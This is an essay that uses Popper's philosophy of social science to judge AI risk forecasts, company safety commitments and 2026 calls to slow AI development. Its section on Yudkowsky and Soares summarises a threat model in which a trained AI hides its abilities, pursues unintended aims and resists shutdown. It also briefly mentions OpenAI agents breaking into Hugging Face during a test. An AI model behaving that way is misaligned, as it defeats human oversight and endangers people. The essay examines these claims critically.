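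Miller (2023) argues in *Putting Science to Work* that engineers apply scientific laws indirectly, and that people badly misunderstand this. For example, someone can learn from Popper's rule that you cannot carry water in a sieve that one design for a bucket will fail, but she still has to invent a bucket that works.

These rules do not favour intervention. Some of Popper's contemporaries thought governments nearly always make things worse because they don't understand what they are interfering with. Popper sympathised more with activists, but he noticed that this pessimism is itself a technological claim, which social scientists can test like any other. It has the form "You cannot achieve this result without that side effect."

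Popper thought the main task of social science was to trace the unintended consequences of intentional actions. His example in the 1948 address is a man who wants to buy a house in a certain district. The man doesn't want to raise house prices there, but he tends to raise them by entering the market as a buyer. A reformer has to consider how people will respond to a reform, including people she never had in mind, just as an engineer has to consider how a wall will respond to the wind.

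### Small steps and whole societies

Popper called reform based on such knowledge piecemeal social engineering. The reformer treats institutions, such as schools, police forces and insurance schemes, as means to an end, and asks whether they serve it. She makes small adjustments, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved" (Popper, quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*). To do that, she has to write down what she expects before she starts.

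Utopian engineering, which Popper also calls holistic, is the attempt to remodel a whole society according to a plan. His main objection is that it is hard to learn from changing so much at once. Suppose a government changes one rule about unemployment benefit and finds that people take longer to find work. It has a fair idea where to look for the cause. If it changes benefits, schools, taxes, land ownership and the courts in the same year and sees the same result, any of these changes, or some combination of them, might be responsible.

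Popper thinks power makes this worse. A plan for the whole of society will hurt many people, so the planners need enough power to override them, and they will be tempted to silence complaints. But planners need complaints to learn that something has gone wrong. He suggests that political power and knowledge of society may be "complementary", so that planners who gain one lose some of the other. He also thinks utopian planners will eventually try to change people to suit the new society. After that, no failure can count against the plan, because the planners can always say that people have not yet adapted.

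The Soviet Union provides some evidence for Popper's view, because producers met the planners' targets in ways the planners didn't want. *We can work it out* (Alexander, 2024) gives two examples from a BBC documentary. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, undertakers still had to make the other 200. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev complained that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers dangerously heavy because officials judged factories by how much raw material they used.

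Alexander also finds a weakness in Popper's argument that planners cannot have the knowledge needed to rebuild a society because they have too little experience of doing it. Lack of experience doesn't prove that trying will fail, and is even a reason to try. Alexander still thinks Popper's conclusion is right, because several governments tried, did enormous harm, and didn't acquire the knowledge. This is a better argument than Popper's, though it shows only that the attempts so far failed.

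Popper rejects the historicist view that a social experiment teaches nothing unless it involves all of society. He replies that people do small social experiments all the time, as when a grocer opens a shop, a monopolist changes a price or a government introduces a new sales tax. But he thinks they lack the habit of looking for their mistakes. He advises sociologists to hope for a Galileo or a Pasteur rather than a Newton or a Darwin.

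Popper allowed that piecemeal reforms could be large. A piecemeal reformer might change a country's constitution, or take many steps that together altered its class structure. Piecemeal reformers differ from utopian planners in being cautious and ready for surprises. Popper thought that utopian planners end up improvising anyway, because unexpected events force them to, but do it badly because they haven't prepared for it.

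### Objections to small steps

Many critics have considered piecemeal engineering a conservative doctrine. Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, notes that Popper advises scientists to invent bold theories but reformers to go slowly. A reformer who starts from existing institutions and changes a little at a time may never reach the arrangements that do the most harm, particularly if powerful people benefit from them.

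The charge seems partly unfair, because Popper told reformers to look for and fight the greatest and most urgent evils, and his examples include unemployment insurance and measures against depressions, which many conservatives of his day opposed. But he offers little help to someone who thinks the evil is the system that produces unemployment. He would ask her which institution she wants to change and how she will know whether the change worked, and she may reasonably feel he has already ruled out her diagnosis.

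Generation Online's *Piecemeal Social engineering and the politics of the critical rationalist attack*, an anonymous polemic from the left, makes the sharper complaint that Popper lets the small reformer rely on ordinary practical experience, such as that of people who queue for tickets, but treats revolutionaries as if they had only a theory. If practical experience counts, workers' shared experience of their lives might also justify a large change. That experience can certainly justify believing that something is wrong. But workers who have never lived under the new system don't know from experience what would happen under it, whereas someone who has queued a hundred times knows what happens when she joins a queue.

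Alexander's objection is the most damaging. He says that Popper offers a false choice between solving problems one at a time and rebuilding everything, because some intertwined problems can only be solved together. He borrows the idea of a hilly landscape from evolutionary biology and treats each point on it as a possible society, with better societies higher up. A reformer who only steps uphill will get stuck on top of the nearest hill, even if there is a higher one across the valley.

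Suppose a city's transport scores 50 out of 100. If the city charges drivers for parking, the score falls to 45, because people have no other way to travel. If it buys more buses and leaves parking free, the score falls to 47, because the buses are expensive and run half empty. If it does both, the score rises to 65. A reformer who tries each measure separately, and drops any that lowers the score, will drop both.

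Popper could fairly reply that trying both measures in one city for a year is still piecemeal, since he never limited a reform to a single measure. But if the city combines them and the score rises only to 55, it won't know whether the buses or the parking charges fell short. It can probably find out when there are two measures, but probably not when there are two hundred. Alexander's historical examples, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain, fall between these extremes. Both governments changed a lot at once, but elections continued and parts of their programmes were undone without the rest. The Supreme Court struck down Roosevelt's National Industrial Recovery Act in 1935, while Social Security survived.

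Popper separates facts from decisions and leaves it to citizens to choose the ends that reformers serve. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that this makes the difference between piecemeal and utopian engineering hard to maintain, because the difference depends partly on which ends are reasonable, and Popper's account of scientific reasoning covers only the means. The same problem affects risk estimates. Even a perfect forecast that a policy would cut the risk of catastrophe from 8 per cent to 2 would not settle whether 2 per cent is acceptable, or how much people should give up to reach it.

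### Four tests for a conditional forecast

Popper never drew up a checklist for forecasts. But his remarks on shelters, trends, refutation and reform suggest four tests for a forecast of the form "if X happens, Y will happen":

1. Someone can bring X about or prevent it, and other people can check whether it has happened.
2. The evidence that X leads to Y comes from more than one unrepeated course of events.
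3. Some result that people could observe would count against the forecast.
4. People can act on the forecast at a scale where they would notice a mistake and could correct it.

The test about action comes from Popper's example of the typhoon and the shelter, and from his demand that scientists' claims be open to checking by others. The test about evidence comes from his argument that nobody can find a law of history by studying the only history there is. That argument leaves room for comparing many histories. Naimisha Forest describes the work of Peter Turchin, who looks for general principles of social change, builds mathematical models of them and tests the models, and who says he does not aim to make unconditional predictions. The test about contrary results is falsifiability, and the test about scale comes from piecemeal engineering.

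The engineer's rule about buttresses passes all four tests. A forecast can fail some tests and still be true. The typhoon forecast, for example, fails the test about action, but people would be foolish to ignore it. People can tell from a failure how far they can use the forecast to choose a policy, and how they would find out that they had chosen badly.

### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state their thesis in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "It" is a superintelligence, an AI much better than any person at almost every mental task, built "using anything remotely like current techniques". In Popper's terms, the rule is that you cannot build a superintelligence with methods like today's and survive.

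Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI's behaviour scores well, instead of writing the rules it follows, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the finished system is trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such training won't reliably produce the aims that the engineers intended. They compare it with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had many children, but whose descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, an AI may behave well in training and pursue something quite different once it has more options.

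Even without hating anyone, a superintelligence with odd aims would have uses for the energy and materials that people depend on, and a reason to stop them from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win a conflict with people for the same reason that a strong chess program beats a beginner.

The last step matters most from Popper's point of view. Engineers usually learn by failing. They can practise on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, but at some point they will have to apply what they have learned to one that could, and their method has to work that time because a failure would leave nobody to correct it. If this is right, piecemeal engineering doesn't work for superintelligence.

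Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions about the future from hard ones. When an ice cube falls into hot water, anyone can predict that it will melt, though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. They think it is similarly hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive and exactly how it would kill people, but easy to predict that it would kill them. They decline to give a date, and present their story of an AI takeover as one way it could happen.

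This is a reasonable distinction, and it separates them from Bukharin, who also wouldn't give a date. Their forecast has a condition, and people would probably notice if a company met it. But it lacks the kind of evidence that makes their examples easy to predict. People have watched ice melt countless times, and physicists know why it happens. Chess programs have beaten beginners in countless games. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the prediction is easy only for someone who already accepts the argument.

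The book's thesis does well on part of the first test, because companies choose whether to build superintelligence and governments could forbid it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement banning anyone from running large collections of advanced chips without supervision. It is less clear whether outsiders could check in time that someone had built a superintelligence, because Yudkowsky and Soares say it might hide its abilities.

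The evidence is mixed. The comparison with evolution rests on one unrepeated history, and evolution differs from training in many ways. For example, engineers can inspect a system and change its training partway through, and evolution had no equivalent. The evidence that trained systems do things their makers didn't intend is better. In one case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Researchers can study such behaviour repeatedly in systems of different sizes. The evidence supports one step in the argument, but it doesn't show that a much more capable system would kill everyone.

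Critics have concentrated on the third test. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, argues in its reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), that nothing people could see before the predicted catastrophe would count against the theory. According to Mechanize, the theory's supporters would take bad behavior by today's models as confirmation, and would explain good behavior by saying the models are too weak to misbehave or are pretending.

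The thesis is falsifiable by Popper's definition. If someone builds a superintelligence by present methods and people survive, they will know that it is false. But nobody should want to run this test, and if the thesis is true, nobody will be left to record the result. The phrase "anything remotely like" also creates a loophole. If a company builds a superintelligence safely with somewhat better methods, the authors could say that it didn't use present ones. They need the phrase, since future discoveries might solve the problem, but to close the loophole they would have to say in advance which discoveries would count.

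Physicists accept the rule against perpetual motion because they have tested the laws behind it in thousands of other experiments, without having to build every possible machine. Yudkowsky and Soares could do something similar by naming results from weaker systems that would lower their confidence. For example, researchers might learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings and find, over several generations of models, that these aims matched what the engineers had intended, even in situations unlike any in training. This would count against the claim that training doesn't produce the intended aims. If Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept even that, the critics who call their claim untestable would be right.

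The fourth test gives the authors their strongest argument. A government that wrongly restricts AI can lift the restriction, though it will have lost years of benefits, perhaps including cures for diseases, whereas a company that wrongly builds a superintelligence can't undo it. Someone who gives the thesis even a modest probability therefore has a Popperian reason not to build one. The proposed agreement raises Popperian worries too, because it would have to cover the world, might last for decades, and would give its enforcers great power. Its enforcers could at least begin with limited steps, such as inspecting the largest data centres, and see what those achieved.

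### If-then commitments

Some AI companies have adopted a more modest kind of conditional. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommended that companies commit to specific safeguards if their models develop specific capabilities. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to prevent ordinary users from getting that help.

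A commitment like this is a promise, which can't be true or false in the way a prediction can. But it rests on a technological prediction that a company cannot keep the danger low if it releases a model with this capability but without this safeguard. That prediction does fairly well on the four tests. The company can measure the capability and choose the safeguard. It can pay people to try to get round the safeguard as often as it likes, and each success is evidence against the safeguard. If the safeguard fails after release, the company can usually withdraw the model, unless someone has already copied it.

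The weak point is measurement. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. Acting on that uncertainty is cautious and doesn't require a precise measurement. But outsiders can check a test score more easily than they can check whether a company has exhausted the ways of ruling something out.

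Anthropic also promised, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in September 2023, to pause if its models became more capable faster than it could make them safe. Under a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026).

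Many people had treated the pledge as a forecast of what Anthropic would do, and as a forecast it proved wrong. The change doesn't refute the technological prediction behind the pledge, because the danger of an unprotected model doesn't depend on how far ahead its maker is. Anthropic changed its decision, and in Popper's terms no fact about danger could have settled that decision. Popper also wrote, "You cannot construct foolproof institutions," and compared institutions to fortresses, which people must design well and also man properly. A rule that a company writes for itself, and can rewrite when the rule becomes a burden, has a weak design.

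There is a case for Anthropic's decision, though. Slowing down alone may be like charging for parking without buying buses. If one company stops and its less careful rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and might even be worse off. Popper would ask how Anthropic could know this, since every company can say the same about every other. But if it is true, a pledge by one company was too small a reform, and the companies would have to slow down together, as Amodei proposed seven months later. Anthropic could still stop after dropping the pledge, as it showed by pausing some riskier training later that year.

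A piecemeal reformer would let someone other than the company decide whether the condition holds, and would apply the rule to its competitors too. A government could make both changes, trying them on one capability before extending them to others.

### Timeline claims as storm warnings

Timeline claims fail the test about action because they contain no condition that anyone could bring about. Their best defence is that they are meant to serve as storm warnings, which Popper himself said can be very valuable, rather than as building instructions.

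The defence is a good one for many readers. Someone who is building a shelter needs to know how long she has. Suppose a minister plans a system for inspecting AI companies that would take three years to set up. If she starts in early 2027, it will be ready in early 2030, some months before Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system. But the forecasters also gave about one chance in four that general AI would arrive before March 2028. The minister can conclude that she needs something simpler that will work within a year, even if it is worse. She couldn't have learned this from any rule about how to design inspections.

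Forecasters may also persuade people to build a shelter in the first place. *The Poverty of Historicism* covers how to reform institutions at length, but has very little on how to get busy people to pay attention to a danger they have never faced. A politician with many urgent problems will reasonably ask how soon this one will matter.

Storm warnings, however, rest on the assumption that the storm does not depend on the people who hear them. A typhoon will arrive on the same day whether or not the town believes the forecast. But the executives, investors and officials who read AI timelines largely determine the date between them, so the forecast they read is partly a forecast of their own decisions. Their reaction to it can also change the date, which is what Popper meant by the Oedipus effect.

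An executive could object that her company can't stop the storm alone. She may be right, but then she is in the position of Popper's house buyer. Each company speeds up because it expects the others to, and perhaps none of them wants the resulting speed. "Storm" accurately describes the outcome as seen from inside one company, but the word would mislead a government, which could act on all the companies at once.

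Avalanche bulletins are a better model for this audience. Skiers set off most of the avalanches that kill skiers, so a forecast that only said an avalanche was likely on Tuesday would leave out what they most need to know. Forecasters in the Alps report how easily a person could release the snow and on which slopes, so skiers can choose another route. An equivalent AI forecast would give a date and the expected danger for each speed of development that companies and governments might choose. A school board could still find the date that seemed most likely, and a minister could see which part of the forecast depended on her decisions.

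## The Oedipus effect in conditional and unconditional forecasts

Popper describes the Oedipus effect in section 5 of *The Poverty of Historicism* and names it after the Greek legend in which an oracle warns the king of Thebes that his son will kill him. The king abandons the baby, so Oedipus grows up without knowing his father, meets him on a road as a stranger and kills him in a quarrel. If the king had ignored the oracle, he would probably have died some other way.

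Popper defines the Oedipus effect as the influence of a prediction, or of any piece of information, on the event it concerns. A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring the event about, and a self-defeating one helps prevent it. Oliveira (1999) gives an example of each in *Popper e o “Efeito Édipo”*. If economists announce that inflation will rise, shopkeepers may raise their prices to protect themselves, and inflation then rises. If economists announce that a product will stay cheap for a while and then become more expensive, people may buy it at once and push the price up early.

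Oliveira dislikes the name "Oedipus effect" because the story of Oedipus illustrates only self-fulfilling predictions. The Book of Jonah contains a self-defeating one. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares the city. A conditional forecast that the city would fall unless its people repented would have been right.

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was an invented bank run, in which people who wrongly believe that a sound bank is failing take out their money and so make it fail. Popper's paper had come out in *Economica* in 1944, although *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists "Oedipus effect" among the later names for Merton's idea and dates it to 1957. Popper's idea is also broader, because it includes predictions that would have come true if nobody had published them, whereas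 Merton's prophecies are false when people first believe them.

### The calendar that nobody could keep

Popper uses the effect to argue that the idea of an exact and detailed calendar of future social events is self-contradictory. If the calendar showed that the price of a share would rise for three days and then fall, traders would sell on the third day, the price would fall that day, and the calendar would be wrong. Social scientists couldn't avoid this for long by keeping the calendar secret, because other scientists could work it out.

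Popper attributes this argument to historicists, in the part of the book where he sets out their case that social science can't copy physics. They add that a social scientist's forecasts are also actions. An economist who knows that she can cause inflation by predicting it may predict whatever suits her, and may not notice her own bias. Oliveira searched the rest of the book for Popper's reply and found none. Most likely, Popper had no reply at the time, since he admits in *Unended Quest* that he once thought the Oedipus effect distinguished the social from the natural sciences.

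"Self-contradictory" is too strong, though. The example works because traders can profit by acting before the predicted fall. Depositors who read a forecast of a bank run have a reason to withdraw their money, which would make the forecast come true, and a calendar of only such forecasts could be exact. The argument does show that a forecaster who ignores her readers will often be wrong, however well she understands the economy as it was before she published.

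Popper changed his mind because, he says, expectations often help to bring about what is expected in biology too, even in molecular biology. He gives no example, but a dog that expects another dog to attack may growl and provoke the attack. He also meant the name "Oedipus effect" as an allusion to psychoanalysts, who he thought had been blind to the effect, although Freud admitted that patients' dreams often reflected their analysts' theories. When an analyst counts such a dream as evidence for his theory, that evidence comes partly from his own influence on the patient.

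Popper says this change of mind led to his 1950 proof about machines that try to predict themselves. Oliveira objects that these machines are abstractions and that people are the only real things like them, so the study of such machines belongs to the human sciences after all. He also objects that scientists test theories by checking predictions, which works only if making the prediction doesn't affect the result. If announcing higher inflation raises inflation and announcing lower inflation lowers it, two economists with incompatible theories could both make successful predictions.

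The objection about machines seems weak now. Programs trade shares based on forecasts, and other programs react to those trades within a fraction of a second. The Oedipus effect needs only something that receives a prediction and can act on it. The objection about testing is much stronger, and it matters for AI forecasts whatever is true of physics. An economist can test her theory by sealing the forecast until the date has passed, but then nobody can use it. If she publishes it, she also has to develop and test a theory of how people will react.

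### What publication can change

Publishing a conditional prediction can affect events in three ways. It can make the condition more or less likely to be met, it can change what happens if the condition is met, and it can change which options people consider.

The forecaster in the earlier invented example put the chance of advanced AI by 2030 at 0.5 without strict regulation, 0.1 with it and 0.38 overall, because she gave regulation a probability of 0.3. Suppose she publishes all of this, ministers take fright, and the probability of regulation rises to 0.6. The total is now

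(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26.

The forecaster's unconditional figure was right until she published it, but her two conditional figures are still right, because publication did not change what happens if there is regulation or what happens if there is none.

Now suppose that AI companies also read the forecast and expect strict rules. They move chips to countries that won't have such rules, and they learn to split large training runs into pieces too small to need a licence. Regulation then works less well, and 0.1 becomes 0.2. The total is

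(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32.

This time a conditional figure is wrong too. A minister who still relies on it will believe that regulation cuts the probability by 0.4, when the reduction is now 0.3.

Companies might also hurry to finish their work before the rules take effect. If the rules never take effect, the extra speed will have raised the probability of advanced AI by 2030, say from 0.5 to 0.6.

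| Reaction to the forecast | Probability of regulation | AI by 2030 without regulation | AI by 2030 with regulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Ministers regulate more readily | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Companies also evade the rules | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Companies also hurry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

The last total is close to the original 0.38, so someone who looked only at the totals might think publication had hardly mattered, although it had changed every number used to calculate them.

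A conditional forecast still holds after publication if readers respond by changing only how likely its condition is, but not if they change what the condition leads to. An unconditional forecast can fail in either case.

A forecast can change the probability of AI given regulation even when its readers change only how likely regulation is. Suppose regulation has no effect, and the forecaster's figure is 0.1 only because governments regulate in the 30 per cent of possible futures where progress is slow anyway. Her forecast persuades governments to regulate in another 30 per cent, where progress is fast and AI arrives half the time. Half of the regulated futures now have a probability of 0.1 and half have 0.5, so the probability given regulation rises to 0.3, although no company has evaded regulation. The overall probability of AI stays at 0.38 because regulation has no effect.

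An unconditional forecaster could look for a figure that will still be correct after she publishes it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such figures often exist, but to find one she would have to know how ministers and companies would react to each figure she might publish, and how their reactions would change the outcome.

The effect of changing people's options is harder to quantify. A minister who had never thought of licensing training runs may consider it after reading the forecast, which is the kind of help that Popper wanted from social science. She may also stop looking for anything better. The companies may think of agreeing among themselves to slow down, which the forecaster had not imagined. The forecaster's 0.5 was for all futures without strict regulation, and these now include futures with such an agreement. If those make up half of the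 unregulated futures, and AI has a probability of 0.2 in them, the 0.5 falls to 0.35.

She could have protected her figure by narrowing the condition to "neither governments nor companies slow AI down". The AI Futures Project did something similar when it assumed in its forecasts that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists have studied the same problem mathematically. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if using it changes the outcome it predicts. In one of its examples, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it judges him likely to default, and the higher interest makes him more likely to default.

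In ordinary machine learning, engineers assume that their data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results once people use a model with those settings. The model's average error is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

Z is a single case, such as one borrower; ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on that case; and E is the average over all cases. The settings θ appear in the formula twice because they affect both the bank's predictions and the borrowers' behaviour.

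The bank might keep retraining its model on its latest borrowers. If the model settles, the result is what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable model, which is the best model for the data that its own use generates. They prove that retraining settles if the model affects the data weakly enough and the measure of error is well behaved, but otherwise it may never settle.

Suppose an app forecasts how many thousand cars will cross a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high, so that the actual number is 15 minus half the forecast. If the app first forecasts 9, then 10.5 thousand cars cross. If it uses each result as its next forecast, the following results are 9.75 and 10.125, and they approach 10, the forecast that would be exactly right. Now suppose drivers react more strongly, and the actual number is 22 minus 1.2 times the forecast. A first forecast of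 9 then leads to 11.2, 8.56 and about 11.7, and the errors keep growing, although a forecast of 10 would again be exactly right.

Retraining is little help in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, because the forecaster can't observe that event repeatedly. Accuracy can also be a bad goal. A bank that charged all its borrowers ruinous interest could correctly predict that they would all default.

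Kim and Perdomo (2023) address this conflict between accurate forecasts and good results in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. For a borrower with features x, such as income and debts, their predictor p(x, ŷ) estimates the probability of default if the bank makes decision ŷ. The bank can change the interest rate without invalidating the forecast, because the predictor has a separate estimate for each rate. In Popper's terms, these estimates are conditional predictions of the form "if you do ŷ, the probability of default is p(x, ŷ)".

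Kim and Perdomo prove that a single predictor of this sort can serve people with many different aims. A bank that wants profit and a charity that wants to keep people out of debt could use the same predictor to make different loans. This is close to Popper's view that scientists should tell citizens what their actions would lead to and leave the choice of ends to them.

The proof assumes that a prediction affects the outcome only through the decision. That holds if a forecast leads a minister to regulate, since regulation is one of the inputs. It fails if the forecast leads companies to prepare ways round the rules, because the same decision then has a different result. Kim and Perdomo also assume that the decision leaves the features x unchanged. Their assumptions exclude the kind of reaction that changed 0.1 to 0.2, so they haven't proved that conditional forecasts are safe from every reaction.

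A forecaster could try to include the companies' preparations among her inputs, but she would then need to know how AI develops under each combination of rules and preparations. Kim and Perdomo's method learns from records of randomly assigned decisions, such as interest rates that a bank sets at random. Nobody can collect such records for AI regulation, because that would require assigning rules at random across many separate worlds.

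### What epidemics show

Epidemic modellers have long faced this problem, since people who are afraid of infection change their behaviour. In September 2014 Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. The paper estimated that, without further measures or changes in people's behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. Health officials eventually recorded about 28,600 cases in the whole epidemic, including those in Guinea. The paper also estimated that the epidemic would start to die out if about 70 per cent of patients received care in places where they were unlikely to infect others.

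The evidence that the forecast prevented a million cases is poor. President Obama had announced the main American effort a week before the estimate came out. Norimitsu Onishi reported in *Empty Ebola Clinics in Liberia Are Seen as Misstep in U.S. Relief Effort* (2015) that the 11 treatment units built by American troops in Liberia had treated only 28 Ebola patients, because cases had fallen before most of the units opened. Many Liberians had already changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and they could see the epidemic around them without needing a forecast to persuade them.

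The influence of a forecast is easier to see in Britain in 2020. On 16 March, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to stop the virus, a scenario they called unlikely. If the government only slowed its spread, about 250,000 would die. That day the prime minister asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later he ordered them to stay at home. By the end of August the official count of deaths in the UK was a little over 41,000.

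Some critics later quoted the estimate of 510,000 deaths as a failed prophecy, although its condition, that no measures would be taken, never held. The lower death toll doesn't confirm the estimate either, since nobody saw what would have happened without measures. The publication date is also weak evidence of how much the forecast changed the government's mind, because the government's scientific advisers had seen the group's work beforehand.

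*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) tried to separate the effect of orders from the effect of people's own caution. It used mobile phone records to compare visits to shops and other businesses in neighbouring US places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 per cent, but legal restrictions explained only about 7 percentage points of this. People began staying away before the orders, and their behaviour closely followed the number of deaths reported in their county. This was an Oedipus effect in Popper's broad sense, because information about the epidemic changed the epidemic, although the information was mostly about deaths that had already happened.

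To measure the effect of information properly, researchers need a comparison group. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) had one. They set up a website where thousands of visitors could listen to unknown songs, see how often others had downloaded them, and download them too. For some visitors they reversed the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared most popular. Most songs that the false ranking promoted became more popular, but the best songs gradually recovered. A false belief can therefore partly fulfil itself while something that doesn't depend on it, in this case how much people like a song, weakens its effect.

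### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

There is no comparison group for AI forecasts, so the best available evidence of their influence is the reasons people have given for their decisions.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Willison lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signatories. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress.

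The claim about automation is a loose forecast with no date, so it would be very hard to refute. It is also unusual because its signatories work for the companies it describes, and those companies could make it false by deciding not to automate their research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they thought no company or country could slow it down alone, and they did not ask for a pause.

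The letter therefore used a forecast as a reason for action. Fortune (2026) quotes the signatories' view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier. A company that thinks it can only race or drop out will probably race. The signatories wanted governments to create another option by making it possible for all the companies to slow down together.

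It is less clear that the letter made regulation more likely. The government had already begun to intervene. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it to have similar capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the growing support for a slowdown to that summer's leaps in AI capabilities. If that is right, the employees' forecast and the interest in their letter had a common cause, and neither may have influenced the other much.

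### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

Several people at AI companies issued warnings in early September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build systems that would be hard or impossible to control. His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. Hubinger attached no condition to his figure, so a reader can't tell how he assumed companies would respond to warnings like his.

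A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, partly because companies were using it to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He was relying on observations of what he thought had already happened, much like the Americans who stayed away from shops when they heard of deaths nearby.

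He made forecasts as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also made the conditional prediction that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time to make AI safer.

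Amodei's conditional prediction has the form that Popper wanted, and it depends on companies both slowing down and using the time well. Companies could do the first without the second. They might announce a slowdown and keep working on more capable systems under another name, just as the companies in the invented example evade regulation. Amodei proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check whether it was doing what it claimed. These evaluators would help to keep a slowdown linked to lower risk after everyone has read the prediction.

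Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly replied that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace frontier AI development, and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. His reply is the clearest documented effect of the essay, since he named Amodei and adopted one of his proposals. Elon Musk also soon wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

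Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. If Trump took the warnings about self-improving AI as proof that there was a prize to win, the warnings may have encouraged the race they were meant to slow. This is conjecture, since he might well have given the same answer if nobody had mentioned self-improvement.

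In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei meant his five main elements as a minimum. Two months after his first essay, then, he was still arguing about what a law should contain. In the meantime, OpenAI had paused some of its training and dropped one release, but it had a newer model out by late November. Those pauses followed security incidents, so they are poor evidence that anybody's forecast slowed AI down. The newer model doesn't show that the warnings failed either, because OpenAI might have released it sooner without them.

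Amodei also argued that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejected the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that good choices can make the risk very small, and that he has to take this position because it justifies Anthropic's strategy. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't count against the claim that the risk depends on choices. Someone could accept that claim and still think the lowest achievable risk is far too high.

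Amodei's forecast about networks of hijacked computers can't be checked until 2027, and even then it may be hard to judge. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, his critics can say he was wrong, and he can say companies took precautions because of warnings like his. Amodei could make the dispute easier to settle by stating in advance how likely he thinks an attack is if companies adopt particular safeguards, and how likely if they don't. Observers could then at least find out which safeguards the companies had adopted and compare what happened with the forecast for that case.

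## Scenarios: the case of AI 2027

Amodei's warning about hijacked computers takes only a sentence, but a scenario describes a whole course of events, and readers often can't tell whether the writer expects those events, fears them or only wants readers to think about them. Climate scientists have had this problem for decades, and they use different words for two kinds of claim to avoid it.

### Projections and predictions

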